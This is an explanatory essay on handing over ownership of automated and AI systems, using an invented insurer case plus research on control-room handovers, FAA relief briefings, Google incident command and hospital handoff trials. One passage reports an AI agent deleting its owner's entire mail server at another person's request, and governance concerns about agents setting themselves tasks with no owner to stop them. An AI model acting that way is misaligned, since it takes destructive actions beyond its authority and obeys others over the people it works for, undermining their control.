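# Handing over responsibility for automated and AI systems: passing on context and authority as well as the name

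## What has to change hands when an accountable owner is replaced

Organisations that run automated systems, including AI systems, usually name one accountable owner for each system, who must answer for what it does and for the decisions about running it. A handoff (British sources mostly write "handover") transfers this responsibility to another person when a shift ends, when staff rotate between posts, or when somebody leaves for good. Changing the name in the record takes seconds, but it doesn't give the new owner the knowledge and powers the job needs. Those have to be transferred separately, and sometimes the new owner doesn't receive them.

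In an invented example, Ruth manages an AI system that settles small claims for an insurer and pays anything under £2,000 without human review. In January, after a storm, it paid several hundred flood claims twice. Ruth excluded flood claims from automatic payment, meaning to lift the exclusion once the vendor had fixed the fault, and told the two colleagues who were in the room. In April she takes a job elsewhere, and the following Monday the company's register lists Tom as the owner. The system still applies Ruth's limit and exclusion, and still sends its alerts to her mailbox. Only an account with a special role can pause payments, and the IT department deleted the only such account when it removed Ruth's access. Tom learns of the exclusion three weeks later, when a complaints handler asks him why flood victims are waiting so long for their money.

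Tom is short of context, which is what an owner must know to decide well, including the system's state, its history, its open problems, and past decisions with the reasons for them. He also has only part of the intervention authority, which is the recognised right to stop, restrict, change or override a system, with the access and resources to do so. As owner he presumably has the right to pause payments, but the access went with Ruth's account. Ability is the skill, time and technical means to use that authority when needed. Even with a working pause button, Tom would need to know what pressing it does to claims already in the queue. A handoff that changes the name but passes on neither context nor authority is a name-only handoff, and Tom's is close to one.

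Nobody asked Tom whether he accepted, either. Acceptance is the incoming owner's explicit statement that responsibility is now theirs, and it fixes the moment of transfer. Without it, the old owner may think their responsibility has ended before the new owner thinks theirs has begun. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), a design for AI agents that pass tasks between care services, requires an obligation to continue until a receiving role accepts it. This rule works between two services that both continue to exist, but less well for a departing employee, who cannot carry an obligation past their last day. The new owner therefore has to accept before the old one leaves.

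### Shift change, rotation and departure

At a shift change, both people know the system and the outgoing person will be back. They tend to lose track of recent state, such as a silenced alarm or a half-finished test. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes one such small detail at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant whose core partly melted in a 1979 accident. Two days before the accident, staff left valves closed after a routine test. No indicator in the control room showed the valves' position, and nobody noticed.

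When an owner rotates to another post in the same organisation, they remain reachable. This helps, but it also removes the pressure to write anything down, so the reasons behind old decisions are forgotten while everyone assumes they can still ask. Colleagues also keep bringing their questions to the old owner because that is the person they know. If the old owner keeps answering them, practical authority stays with someone who is no longer accountable for the result.

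A permanent departure closes the line altogether. Every question that nobody thought of before the last day depends on a former employee's goodwill. Access disappears too, for good security reasons, along with any power that the organisation had granted to the person by name. (This account of the three cases is reasoning from who can still be reached. It is not a measured result.)

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, make a related distinction for software that AI agents largely build and run under one responsible person. They define takeoverability as whether, in a formal transfer, a new authorised person can identify the current approved version, get the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents, restore service and assume the responsibilities of the post. Resilience to absence is whether the system can carry on safely, reduce its own functions or wait in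 a controlled state while the responsible person is temporarily away. Their framework is theoretical and has not yet been tested, but the distinction fits the insurer's case well. Ruth's system ran for three weeks without problems in her absence, which is why nobody noticed that Tom could not take it over.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

Engineers who design cars that share the driving with a human have had to work out which of these things must match which. Research on highly automated vehicles, some of it in the European project HAVEit, produced a compact model with four terms:

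- Control is influencing a situation so that it develops the way the controlling party prefers. It normally runs as a loop of perceiving, choosing an action and acting.
- Ability is having the means or skill to do that, including time, tools and staff.
- Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do.
- Responsibility comes in twice. People assign it beforehand to motivate someone to act, and they use it afterwards to judge that person.

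The model relates three of them in order of size, each measured as a portion of control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

It is unfair to hold people accountable for more than they are allowed to control. It is also unwise to let them control more than they are able to, because they cannot carry out those decisions properly.

Applied to Tom's first Monday, with four of the decisions that come with the post, the model gives this:

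| Decision | Does Tom answer for it? | May he take it? | Can he take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause all payments | Yes | Yes | No, the account with the special role is gone |
| Change the £2,000 limit | Yes | No, the finance director gave that power to Ruth by name | No |
| Lift the flood exclusion | Yes | Yes | Not sensibly, since he does not know whether the vendor fixed the fault |
| Sign the monthly report | Yes | Yes | Yes |

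The new owner is responsible for four decisions, has the authority to make three and has the ability to make one. On the Friday before, Ruth had all three for all four decisions. The count is crude, because pausing payments matters much more than signing a report, but it shows that the order has completely reversed while the register shows no problem.

The model has no separate term for context. It includes knowledge under ability, because someone who cannot perceive the situation cannot choose the right action. For handoffs it seems better to separate context from ability, since organisations repair them differently. IT can restore an account in an afternoon, but nobody can restore Ruth's reasons that way.

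Two more ideas from the same research apply here. The first is the gap between the responsibility that others assign to a person and the responsibility that the person feels. An entry in a register changes only what is assigned, and acceptance is meant to bring the person's own sense of responsibility into line with it. The second is the control deficit, in which the driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software records the driver as in control. HAVEit's engineers guarded against this with "interlocked transitions". The car gives up control only when the driver has clearly taken over by putting hands on the wheel, applying force to the wheel or a pedal, or pressing a button. If the driver does not respond to escalating alarms, the car brings itself to a safe stop and waits. An insurer could do something similar by holding automatic payments until Tom confirmed that he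 was in charge. Few insurers would accept that for long, but they might tolerate a lower payment limit until he confirmed.

The inequalities are a design rule argued from fairness and good sense, and the experiments around them concerned drivers, not managers. The engineers also knowingly broke the condition that authority should not exceed ability. In an emergency that leaves a human too little time to react, the car takes control, but the driver keeps the right to override it because the law required that. A new owner should probably have similar authority to stop the system from the first day, before fully understanding it. Otherwise, nobody will have that authority for a time. The condition that responsibility should not exceed authority looks firmer.

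### Answering for what one cannot control

Accident researchers described that condition earlier. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods and colleagues (1994) use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for the situation of people who are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary. Whatever these people decide to do, they can be judged wrong in hindsight.

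One of their two main examples is Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear power plant. After Three Mile Island, the American regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures, and this plant's managers required staff to follow them to the letter. But the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Technicians broke the rule if they departed from a procedure, did a bad job if they followed a bad one, and held up the plant if they waited for formal permission. They also faced personal fines for errors. Staff coped by building what Hirschhorn called a covert work system. One worker said they did "what the boss wanted, not what he said".

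The other example is closer to AI. An expert system, an older kind of diagnostic program, prompts a human for information and works out the solution by itself. The human is responsible for the diagnosis, but the program controls the reasoning. The human can err by rejecting good advice, by following bad advice, or by rightly distrusting the advice but then failing to find the correct answer alone. Tom is in much the same position with the claims system, and he also cannot reach the predecessor who chose its settings.

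According to Woods and colleagues, "limited but consistent" evidence suggests that splitting authority from responsibility damages an operation's capacity to handle surprises beyond its planned routines. If they are right, a handoff that passes on only the name can look fine for months and fail in the first unusual week. They also observe that people who advise one another tend to pass on authority and responsibility together, so the split seems to come more from the forms, permissions and machines that organisations put between people than from how people deal with each other.

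The double bind describes a person's position before and during a failure. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes what happens afterward. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but had neither the information nor the authority to correct it. They had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline blamed it primarily on human error.

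Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses. In that case the press blamed the computer. The story became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. On this account, crumple zones form in the first days after a highly public accident, before anyone knows much. The argument rests on a handful of famous cases and concerns how the public, mainly the American public, assigns blame. Elish leaves legal liability aside.

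The people in Elish's examples are mostly at the controls, such as pilots, plant operators and the safety driver of a test car. A registered owner like Tom is further from the machine, but he is the person closest to the paperwork, which is an obvious place for a journalist or an auditor to start, so the idea fits him fairly well too. Recent writing on AI already extends it beyond people at the controls. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which advises smaller companies on AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools), warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems.

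### Why some knowledge does not survive being written down

The obvious remedy is a handover file, and UK financial regulation already expects handover material when a senior manager changes. A file helps, but even a carefully prepared one has limits.

Some of an experienced owner's knowledge is tacit, meaning that the owner uses it but can't state it in full or doesn't think to. According to *Behind Human Error*, this matters for anyone who works from written instructions, because the instructions cover only the situations the writer foresaw, and the reader has to fill the gaps from an understanding of what the steps are for. In an experiment by Smith and Goodman, people assembling an electrical circuit made more errors with a bare list of steps than with steps plus an explanation of how the device was built and worked. A handover file should therefore explain the reasons for the system's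 settings as well as list them.

An outgoing owner may also be unable to explain some of their decisions. An anaesthetist, for example, weighs the patient's safety against costs, delays, the risk of a lawsuit and good relations with the surgeons. Job descriptions rarely mention such compromises, and even an interview with the expert may not reveal them, because practitioners may never make them consciously. Ruth's £2,000 limit is probably a similar compromise between fraud, staff costs and customers' patience, but if asked why she chose it, she might honestly reply that it seemed to work.

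The new owner also needs common ground, meaning what two people both know and know that they share, so that neither has to say it. Suppose Ruth had left a note saying "flood exclusion on until the fix is in". The two colleagues who were in the room in January would understand it, but Tom could not tell which fix she meant or who would tell him about it. In conversation, people clear up this kind of gap all the time because the listener looks puzzled or asks, but Tom can't ask the writer of a file who has gone. This is the main argument for an overlap, a period in which the outgoing and incoming owners work on the system together. A longer file is a poor substitute because, as Woods and colleagues point out, wording elaborate enough for every exception gets in the reader's way in ordinary cases.

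Hirschhorn's idea of a covert work system suggests that a handover can also lose knowledge of unofficial practices. A departing manager who kept things running by quietly ignoring a policy has little reason to say so in a signed document. A successor might hear about it in conversation but will almost certainly not find it in the file.

### The RACI chart

Many organisations record who does what in a RACI chart. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from a project office at the University of California, San Francisco, describes the usual form. Each row is a task, each column is a job title, and each cell holds a letter. R (responsible) marks the person who does the work, and A (accountable) marks the person who ultimately answers for it. C (consulted) marks anyone who must give input before a decision, and I (informed) marks anyone who must hear about it afterwards.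 A row can have several Cs and Is but only one A.

Sources define the RACI letters differently. Coursera's *What is a RACI Chart?* defines R as the decision-maker who is ultimately responsible for the task, while UCSF gives that role to A. A successor who finds an R beside their job title would do well to ask which definition the company uses.

*AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations* (Engel and Duske, 2025) applies the chart to AI, drawing on a literature review and interviews with nine AI governance leaders at multinational companies. Its design concentrates accountability in top executives and spreads responsibility over specialist AI roles. The executives have plenty of authority but may lack the context. When a specialist leaves and takes their knowledge with them, the chart still lists the executive as accountable.

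A RACI chart leaves out people's powers. As Wang and Liu note, a role matrix may record who is accountable without settling whether one person can overrule another's final decision to accept the remaining risk. The chart also has no place for what the accountable person must know. Because its columns carry job titles, it can stay the same when Ruth leaves and still be correct. This becomes a problem when an organisation treats an up-to-date chart as proof that a handoff took place, but it is not a criticism of the chart as a tool for planning projects.

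### What a single name achieves

There is still a good case for putting one name against each system. When many people contribute to a system, each can point to the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. She gave the example of the Therac-25, where so many programmers and executives were involved that it was unclear what each key individual had to answer for. AI agents raise a more immediate practical worry. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that governance practitioners fear agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down. It argues that in large organisations a clear owner helps to get problems fixed quickly and stop them spreading.

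DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that human operators know before they act that misusing authority could lose them a job or professional standing, whereas an AI system has neither to lose. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but people and institutions bear the consequences of its actions. Only a person can feel the pressure of possible loss in advance, and a rule that everybody is accountable leaves each person feeling very little of it.

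The name alone does not deliver all these benefits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, as *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises them, and naming Tom closes only the culpability gap, in which there is nobody to blame. Even that gap is closed perhaps unjustly, and maybe only on paper. In the moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why something happened. Both remain open because Tom lacks the context to explain the flood exclusion. The active responsibility gap, in which nobody is in a position to prevent the harm, also remains open because he cannot press the button.

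The deterrent that DeBardeleben describes also requires the named owner to have control over the system, because fear of consequences improves decisions only if the person who is afraid makes those decisions. An owner without working controls is more likely to respond by writing memos to protect themselves.

Naming an owner also does not ensure that an AI agent will answer to that person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The paper finds that people around such agents treat the owner as the responsible party, but the agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner.

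A handoff that passes on only the name still has some value, because it gives outsiders someone to ask. The complaints handler found Tom, and although Tom knew nothing, he could start telephoning. Having nobody to find is worse. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that an owner dies while the agent goes on operating, with no identifiable person behind it. That would be an orphaned system, one that keeps running although nobody who is able to act knows they are responsible for it. A name-only handoff can come close to the same condition. Some identity software now reassigns AI agents automatically when their owner leaves, so the new owner may not know they are responsible.

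### The right to act and the power to stop

The authority to intervene is often split between parties from the start, although so far it has looked like a single bundle that Ruth held and Tom should have received. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates an AI agent's mandate from its ownership. The mandate is the agent's authority to act on behalf of a person or organisation, who can revoke it. The owner, in Ferreira's operational sense, keeps the agent running and can shut it down. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's right to act for the customer but does not switch the agent off. Someone else may hold the power to do that, as when a vendor operates an agent under a customer's mandate.

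Suppose a vendor hosts the insurer's claims system. The insurer can withdraw permission to pay claims in its name, but the vendor's engineers control the servers. Ruth may have known whom to call at the vendor at night, and the contract may say that the vendor will shut the system down only on her instruction. Updating the insurer's own register would not give Tom that knowledge or authority. A complete handoff would also have to replace Ruth with Tom as the vendor's authorized contact, and somebody would have to check that the vendor now follows Tom's instructions.

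Ferreira, who is affiliated with an AI company, offers a theory without empirical results. The distinction needs little proof, though, because anyone can check it against a hosting contract. Ferreira also requires every agent to have an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down, regardless of who holds the mandate.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a design for digital identities for AI agents, also separates two relations, but it defines them differently. Ownership ties an agent to the human who is responsible for it, and delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act, which the human can revoke early. "Owner" therefore means the responsible human in this scheme and the party that controls the off switch in the other. If a register has only a single field marked "owner", the incoming person has to find out which of these roles they have taken on.

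## How control rooms and incident teams hand over, as observed on the job

Control rooms change the person in charge several times a day, so their staff have far more practice at handovers than an insurer has at replacing a manager. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) compiled observations of handovers from four kinds of control room in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, hoping that hospitals could use what they found.

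| Setting | Hours of observation | People and handoffs | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle mission control at NASA's Johnson Space Center, Texas | 67 | 5 people, 16 shift changes | 10 minutes |
| Two nuclear power plants in Canada | 177 | 27 people; interviews with all of them, observation of most at a shift change | 10–15 minutes |
| A railroad dispatch centre in the United States | 60 | 15 people, 7 shift changes | 5–10 minutes |
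| An ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto | 118 | 22 people, break handoffs on 11 shifts, 3 interviews | 1–5 minutes |

Only the mission control observers had set out to study how people bring each other up to date. The others had studied how operators monitor a plant, how dispatchers plan the use of track, and what software would help ambulance dispatchers. The team therefore drew up a list of 21 handoff strategies, partly from the earlier mission control research and partly by brainstorming about hospitals and other workplaces. Each original observer then searched their existing notes for signs of each strategy, a second person who knew the setting checked the interpretation, and the analysts talked through their disagreements. The list included only strategies that an observer can see, so it left out mental ones such as imagining how a fault might develop.

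The earlier mission control research also listed what can go wrong when a handoff fails. The incoming person may have a false picture of the system, miss an important event, or be unprepared for its consequences. They may fail to anticipate what comes next or lack knowledge a task requires. Work in progress can be dropped or done twice, and goals or plans can shift for no good reason.

The team found 19 of the 21 strategies in at least one setting. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because much of the list came from mission control, and mission control was then one of the four places where they looked for it. How unevenly the strategies spread is more informative. Sorted by what each one passes on, with a last group for those that protect or check the handoff itself, they look like this:

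| Passes on | Strategy | Where |
|---|---|---|
| State | Incoming person checks the current status | All four |
| | Incoming person reads recent logs | All four |
| | Incoming person reviews automatic records of sensor changes | Staff reported it "as needed"; no observer saw it |
| | On-call staff keep up with the system between duties | Mission control |
| | Outgoing person worked the previous shift | All four, except break relief in Toronto |
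| | Outgoing person writes a summary first | Mission control |
| | Update follows the same order every time | None |
| Reasons | Face-to-face update with questions | All four |
| | Incoming person raises topics too | All four; in Toronto only to fill apparent gaps |
| | Outgoing team gives its stance on changes of plan | Mission control |
| Open work | Incoming person gets paperwork with handwritten notes | All four |
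| | Both avoid starting new actions during the update | All four |
| | Transfer waits until a critical activity is over | All four; long delays rare |
| Authority | One unambiguous act transfers responsibility | All four |
| | Others can see at a glance who is responsible | All four |
| | Incoming person gets first access to tools and the latest information | All four |
| Protection and checks | Others limit interruptions | All but Toronto |
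| | Other colleagues give updates as well | Mission control, Toronto |
| | Colleagues overhear the update | Mission control, Toronto |
| | Incoming person reads the information back | None |
| | Outgoing person watches the incoming one work | Routine in mission control, rare elsewhere |

### What the four rooms pass on

In all four rooms the incoming person could see most of the system's state without anyone describing it, so the conversation could concentrate on exceptions. Nuclear operators "walk the board", going along the control panels and alarms. In Toronto, a map shows the ambulances' satellite positions, so the dispatcher doesn't recite them but does mention an ambulance whose position is wrong or whose stretcher is broken. Somebody taking over an AI system often has a dashboard too, but Tom's could have shown him every payment without showing that the flood exclusion was temporary.

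Automatic logs have the same weakness. Patterson and colleagues thought they could supplement a conversation but not replace it, because the logs of 2004 could not highlight unexpected events, non-routine plans or urgent priorities. Software has since become much better at detecting unexpected events, but plans that nobody typed in are still missing from the log.

Passing on reasons was much rarer. Every mission control update that the observers saw included the outgoing team's stance on possible changes of plan. In one case an auxiliary power unit had a hydraulic leak, and the outgoing controller thought the crew should switch it off during re-entry to avoid depending on a faulty system. The decision at the time was to leave it on. The incoming controller, knowing the outgoing controller's view, could make and defend the recommendation if the question came up again. The observers found nothing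 like this in the plants or the two dispatch centres. Perhaps work there follows set rules more closely, so people have fewer judgements to pass on, or perhaps observers who were studying something else didn't note it.

People used scraps of paper as well as speech to hand over unfinished work. Toronto dispatchers marked ambulance crews' meal breaks on a form that stayed on the desk for the next person. Nobody considered such notes important enough for the official record, but they helped the work continue. Staff in all four rooms also finished short critical tasks before handing over. In one exceptional case, a mission controller kept responsibility for several extra hours because the team had not yet worked out what was wrong with a power unit.

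The incoming person took over authority through an act that everybody in the room could see, either taking the seat or plugging in a headset and starting to answer calls. A Toronto dispatcher called it "almost insulting" to plug in before the outgoing person had handed over. By custom, the outgoing person stayed responsible until the update ended and was usually out of reach afterwards, which left no doubt about who was in charge. An AI system has no seat to take over. Nurses have the same problem, and Patterson and colleagues suggest they use a token that changes hands with the patient, such as a phone, a pager or an index card. The phone that receives an AI system's alerts might serve as the token for the system's owner, provided that somebody remembers to pass it on.

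Mission control also had the most thorough checks. The incoming controller for mechanical systems heard from the outgoing controller and three incoming support staff, then briefed the incoming flight director. The outgoing shift listened to this briefing and could correct mistakes. The two controllers were scheduled to overlap for an hour. Elsewhere, outgoing staff stayed on to watch only when the situation was unusual or the newcomer was in training.

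Nobody saw two of the strategies, repeating the information back and covering topics in a fixed order, though handoff advice might well include both. Their absence is weak evidence against them, because the people in these rooms asked questions, which also tests understanding, and had displays to remind them of topics they might otherwise have skipped. Air traffic control has since moved at least partly toward a fixed order, with a written checklist.

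### The position relief briefing

An air traffic controller works a "position", such as one sector of airspace, and hands it to a colleague at each break. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), the current order of the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out four stages:

1. Preview. The relieving controller follows the checklist, reads the status displays, looks over the equipment and traffic, and listens to the radio. They then tell the colleague at the position that the spoken briefing may begin.
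2. Verbal briefing. The outgoing controller explains anything abnormal that the displays don't show, then covers the weather, the traffic and the communication status of each known aircraft (some facilities have an indicator for this). The relieving controller asks whatever they need to understand the situation, and the outgoing controller must answer completely.
3. Assumption of responsibility. The relieving controller states, or otherwise signals, that they have taken the position. The outgoing controller releases it and makes a mental note of the time.
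4. Review. The new controller verifies what they have learned and checks the equipment. The old one goes back over the checklist and notes for omissions, watches whether the new one needs help, and provides or summons it. Then the old controller signs the new one on, using the time noted in stage 3, and signs off.

Responsibility passes in the third stage, and the person receiving it speaks first. The written record is made afterwards and gives the time of the transfer. Tom's company instead changed the register first, and the transfer might or might not follow.

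The outgoing and relieving controllers share equal responsibility for a complete and accurate briefing. The outgoing controller must give it, and the relieving controller must insist on it and settle any open questions before taking over. A controller who takes over after a poor briefing therefore shares the blame for it.

The FAA asks controllers to record each item of status information as soon as they can during the shift, because people who rely on memory forget things. The incoming controller reads the displays before the briefing, which should cover only what the displays can't, because talking adds work while the outgoing controller is still handling aircraft. The FAA also warns against rushing and asks for extra care when several people change places at once, for example when two positions merge. A company has a similar problem when a reorganisation moves five system owners on the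 same day.

The FAA revised this procedure in 2011 after several losses of communication with aircraft, according to its *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011). Since 9 July 2026, controllers must also reference their facility's relief checklist, printed or electronic, during the briefing. The FAA's *Explanation of Changes* describes a stricter requirement, to display the checklist through every phase, but the order itself only requires controllers to reference it.

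Some of what controllers do isn't on any checklist. In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a controller describes taking in the mood of the radar room before receiving an assignment. Whether colleagues are leaning back and chatting or hunched over their screens suggests how busy their sectors are.

### Errors soon after a change of controller

Even with careful handovers, the first minutes afterwards look risky. AeroSafety World (2008) reported on an FAA review of research into operational errors, in which controllers let aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. The review suggested that a disproportionate number of these errors happen in a controller's first 10 minutes on position.

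The FAA's researchers said they did not know whether the relief process or something unrelated to it caused the early peak in errors. Earlier work on the briefing had not removed the peak, and only a small percentage of error reports named the relief briefing as a cause. A controller taking over may need time to build a mental picture of the traffic, however good the briefing was. The way errors are counted could also explain part of the peak. Every stint at a position includes a first 10 minutes, but only the long ones include a ninetieth minute, so early errors would outnumber late ones even at a constant risk unless the count allows for this.

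The early peak is a better argument for the fourth stage of the relief procedure, in which the old controller stays to watch, than for a longer briefing. If the danger comes in the newcomer's first minutes of real work, a colleague beside them can catch a mistake that no briefing would have prevented.

### The incident commander at Google

Google's site reliability engineers keep its online services running. During a serious outage, one of them becomes incident commander, a role Google adapted from a system firefighters created in 1968 for managing wildfires. The commander keeps track of the overall situation, assigns work to others, and holds every role they haven't delegated. A successor needs to know which jobs other people already have, because the successor takes on all the rest, including any job nobody has thought about.

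Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in its first book on site reliability engineering, asks for a "clear, live handoff" at the end of the working day:

1. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, by phone or video call if they work in different places.
2. Once the successor is fully informed, the outgoing commander asks, "You're now the incident commander, okay?"
3. The outgoing commander stays on the call until the successor firmly acknowledges the handoff.
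4. The others working on the incident hear who now leads it.

At Google, the outgoing commander speaks first, asking the incoming one to accept the role, whereas an air traffic controller waits for the relieving colleague to claim the position. In both procedures, the transfer happens only when the receiving person accepts it. The spoken question matters more at Google because the two commanders may be in different countries and unable to see who has taken over.

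To support the call, the commander keeps a live record of the incident in a document that several people can edit at once. Google cares more that this record works than that it is tidy. Someone in a planning role arranges handoffs and tracks how the system differs from its normal state, so that engineers can reverse the temporary changes afterwards. If Tom had been given a list like this, he would have known about the flood exclusion on his first morning.

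The chapter illustrates its advice with an invented outage. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of a later book, describes a real one. Early one Thursday, customers in Europe found they could not create new clusters, the groups of machines that run their software. Zara, the engineer on call in London, received the first alert at 6:41 a.m. Pacific time and became commander by default. By 9:10 a dozen people had joined the chat channel and nobody knew the cause. On-call duty normally moved from London to Seattle at 10, but Zara handed command over early to Il-Seong, a senior engineer in Seattle who had more experience with the incident procedure. He made her head of operations, so she kept working on the problem under his command. The team found a plausible cause at 9:56, and the errors stopped by 12:11.

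Google's review criticises the period before the handoff, when the first responders investigated separately and Zara had not set up a formal structure. It does not quote the words she and Il-Seong used to transfer command. The case therefore shows a handoff made at a sensible moment, for reasons of experience rather than schedule, but we can't tell from it whether the spoken formula helped.

### What a newcomer notices

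Handoffs carry risks, but they can also help people catch errors. People who have worked on a problem for hours can commit a fixation error, holding on to an explanation after the evidence contradicts it. A newcomer isn't yet committed to that explanation. Patterson and colleagues cite earlier research in which a fresh perspective increased the detection of such errors.

In 16 shift changes among mechanical systems staff at mission control, the observers recorded 75 questions. Eight were attempts to find errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?", or about one for every two handoffs. The rest opened a topic, asked for detail or confirmed that the listener had understood. Incoming staff do therefore check for errors, but the paper does not report how many of the eight questions uncovered a mistake.

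PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, rotated its on-call engineers and its commander every four hours during an outage of more than 10 hours in October 2017. In Google's chapter on incident response, the company credits the rotation with giving people rest and bringing in new ideas. This is the company's own impression of a single outage, and it has no comparison case. In the Google outage, Il-Seong first checked whether that day's software release could have caused the failure, and ruled it out. He did this before taking command, and he was also more experienced than the person he relieved, so we can't attribute his usefulness to freshness alone.

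A thorough briefing can make it harder for the incoming controller to take a fresh view. An outgoing controller who explains the team's stance passes on valuable reasons, but may also pass on the team's fixation. Looking at the system before hearing the briefing, as the FAA requires, probably helps, because the newcomer can form an impression before hearing someone else's. It would also help if the outgoing controller separated what they had checked from what they had concluded. Neither suggestion was tested in these observations.

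### How far this carries over to a permanent successor

These observations are good evidence of what trained people do under pressure. They also show that the habits are practicable, since the Toronto ambulance dispatchers usually complete a handoff in five minutes or less. They can't show that any particular habit prevents harm. Disasters are rare in such rooms, so an observer can hardly tell a useful habit from a harmless ritual. Patterson and colleagues say they did not evaluate effectiveness, and because they reused old notes, they could not say which strategies people had used in which handoff. Identifying the useful habits takes comparisons, such as hospital trials of structured handoffs, and investigations of shift changes that failed.

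A permanent change of owner differs from a shift change in ways that affect how well these habits can be copied. The two people at a shift change normally hold the same qualification and do the same job, while Tom may never have run a claims system. A ten-minute briefing is enough to cover one shift, but Ruth would have had to explain decisions going back months and the reasons for them. In three of the four control rooms, observers did not see staff pass on reasons at all. A controller can also stay a few hours longer to finish diagnosing a fault, which an employee on their last day can't do.

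Other parts depend much less on the timescale. A new owner can look over the system before the briefing, refuse to accept responsibility until somebody has answered the open questions, and make sure everyone else knows who is in charge. Checking the equipment straight after the transfer would have been especially useful to Tom. If he had taken over a week before Ruth left and tried to pause payments that same day, he would have found that none of his accounts could do it while there was still time to create one that could.

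But the overlap has to be longer when the system moves slowly. Incoming mission controllers can raise most of their doubts during the hour they spend side by side with the outgoing one, because the system is active and the relevant events are recent. Tom would not have thought to ask about flood claims until he saw some waiting, which might take weeks.

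## Trials and record studies of changing the person in charge

Hospitals are a better place than control rooms to study whether a careful handover prevents harm, because they change doctors several times a day, keep a record on every patient, and see enough complications to count. Some researchers have introduced a new handoff routine and compared error rates before and after. Others have used old records to compare patients whose doctor changed with patients whose doctor stayed. Software companies also keep useful records, which link each defect to a piece of code and to the engineers who worked on that code.

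None of these studies followed the owner of an AI system. Their effect sizes therefore won't apply to Tom's insurer, though some of the reasons for those effects might.

### A fatal handoff and a five-part remedy

Starmer and Landrigan (2018), in *Signout Fallout*, analyse a handoff that ended in a death. A 43-year-old woman was in intensive care with bleeding around a mass in her brain. On the fourth day her doctors decided to start a low dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, if that day's scan showed no change. The senior doctor told a junior colleague the plan without naming a dose, and the junior colleague told the doctor on call that night to "start heparin if the CT scan is unchanged". The night doctor saw a history of irregular heartbeat in the patient's records, concluded that the day team wanted a full dose, and ordered one. The bleeding got much worse and the patient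 died.

The night doctor had all the authority he needed, but he made a plausible guess at the dose because he didn't know what the heparin was for. Tom would be guessing in the same way if he lifted the flood exclusion.

Starmer and Landrigan helped to develop I-PASS, a structured handoff for hospital doctors, meaning one that follows a set order of topics and includes questions and a check of understanding. The name is a mnemonic for its five parts:

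- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
- Patient summary: what brought the patient in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan.
- Action list: what the incoming doctor has to do.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong or change, and what to do then.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor sums up the main points aloud and asks about anything unclear.

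In the heparin case, the day team passed on an incomplete contingency plan. According to Starmer and Landrigan, a plan that stated the dose, or a spoken summary from the night doctor, could have prevented the death. A summary makes the receiver say what he is about to do while someone who can correct him is listening. Yet observers in the four control rooms saw nobody repeat information back.

The I-PASS mnemonic is one part of a larger program. In the version that researchers tested first, doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and could study further on a computer. Senior doctors learned to watch handoffs and give feedback. The hospitals built the mnemonic's five headings into their written handoff forms and ran a campaign with posters and a logo. A company that copied only the headings would be taking the easiest part to adopt, and nobody knows how much of the program's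 effect comes from that part.

### Nine hospitals, before and after

Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested the package on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the package, and then measured errors again for the same six months of the following year. A research nurse at each hospital looked for errors in patients' records, incident reports and reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

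| Per 100 admissions | Before (5,516 admissions) | After (5,224 admissions) | Change, with rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower (17% to 29%) |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower (15% to 42%) |
| Harm that no better care would have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | No significant change |

The intervals are a rough calculation from the published counts, which assumes that errors are independent. Errors cluster in particular patients and wards, so the real intervals are probably wider, but both p-values were below 0.001.

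The main threat to the study's conclusion is that it had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved on those wards between the two measurements would count in the programme's favour. The hospitals started in three waves, though, which makes it less likely that one outside event explains the result. The rate of unpreventable harm also stayed about the same, and it should have fallen too if staff had just become less careful about reporting problems. But the research nurses knew which period they were working in, and the two doctors agreed on how to classify an incident only about 70% of the time.

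Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals and rose slightly at two others, by an amount that chance could explain. Judging by the counts for each site, roughly two thirds of the net fall came from two hospitals that had started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions. All nine hospitals had improved their handoffs, so better communication didn't reliably reduce errors.

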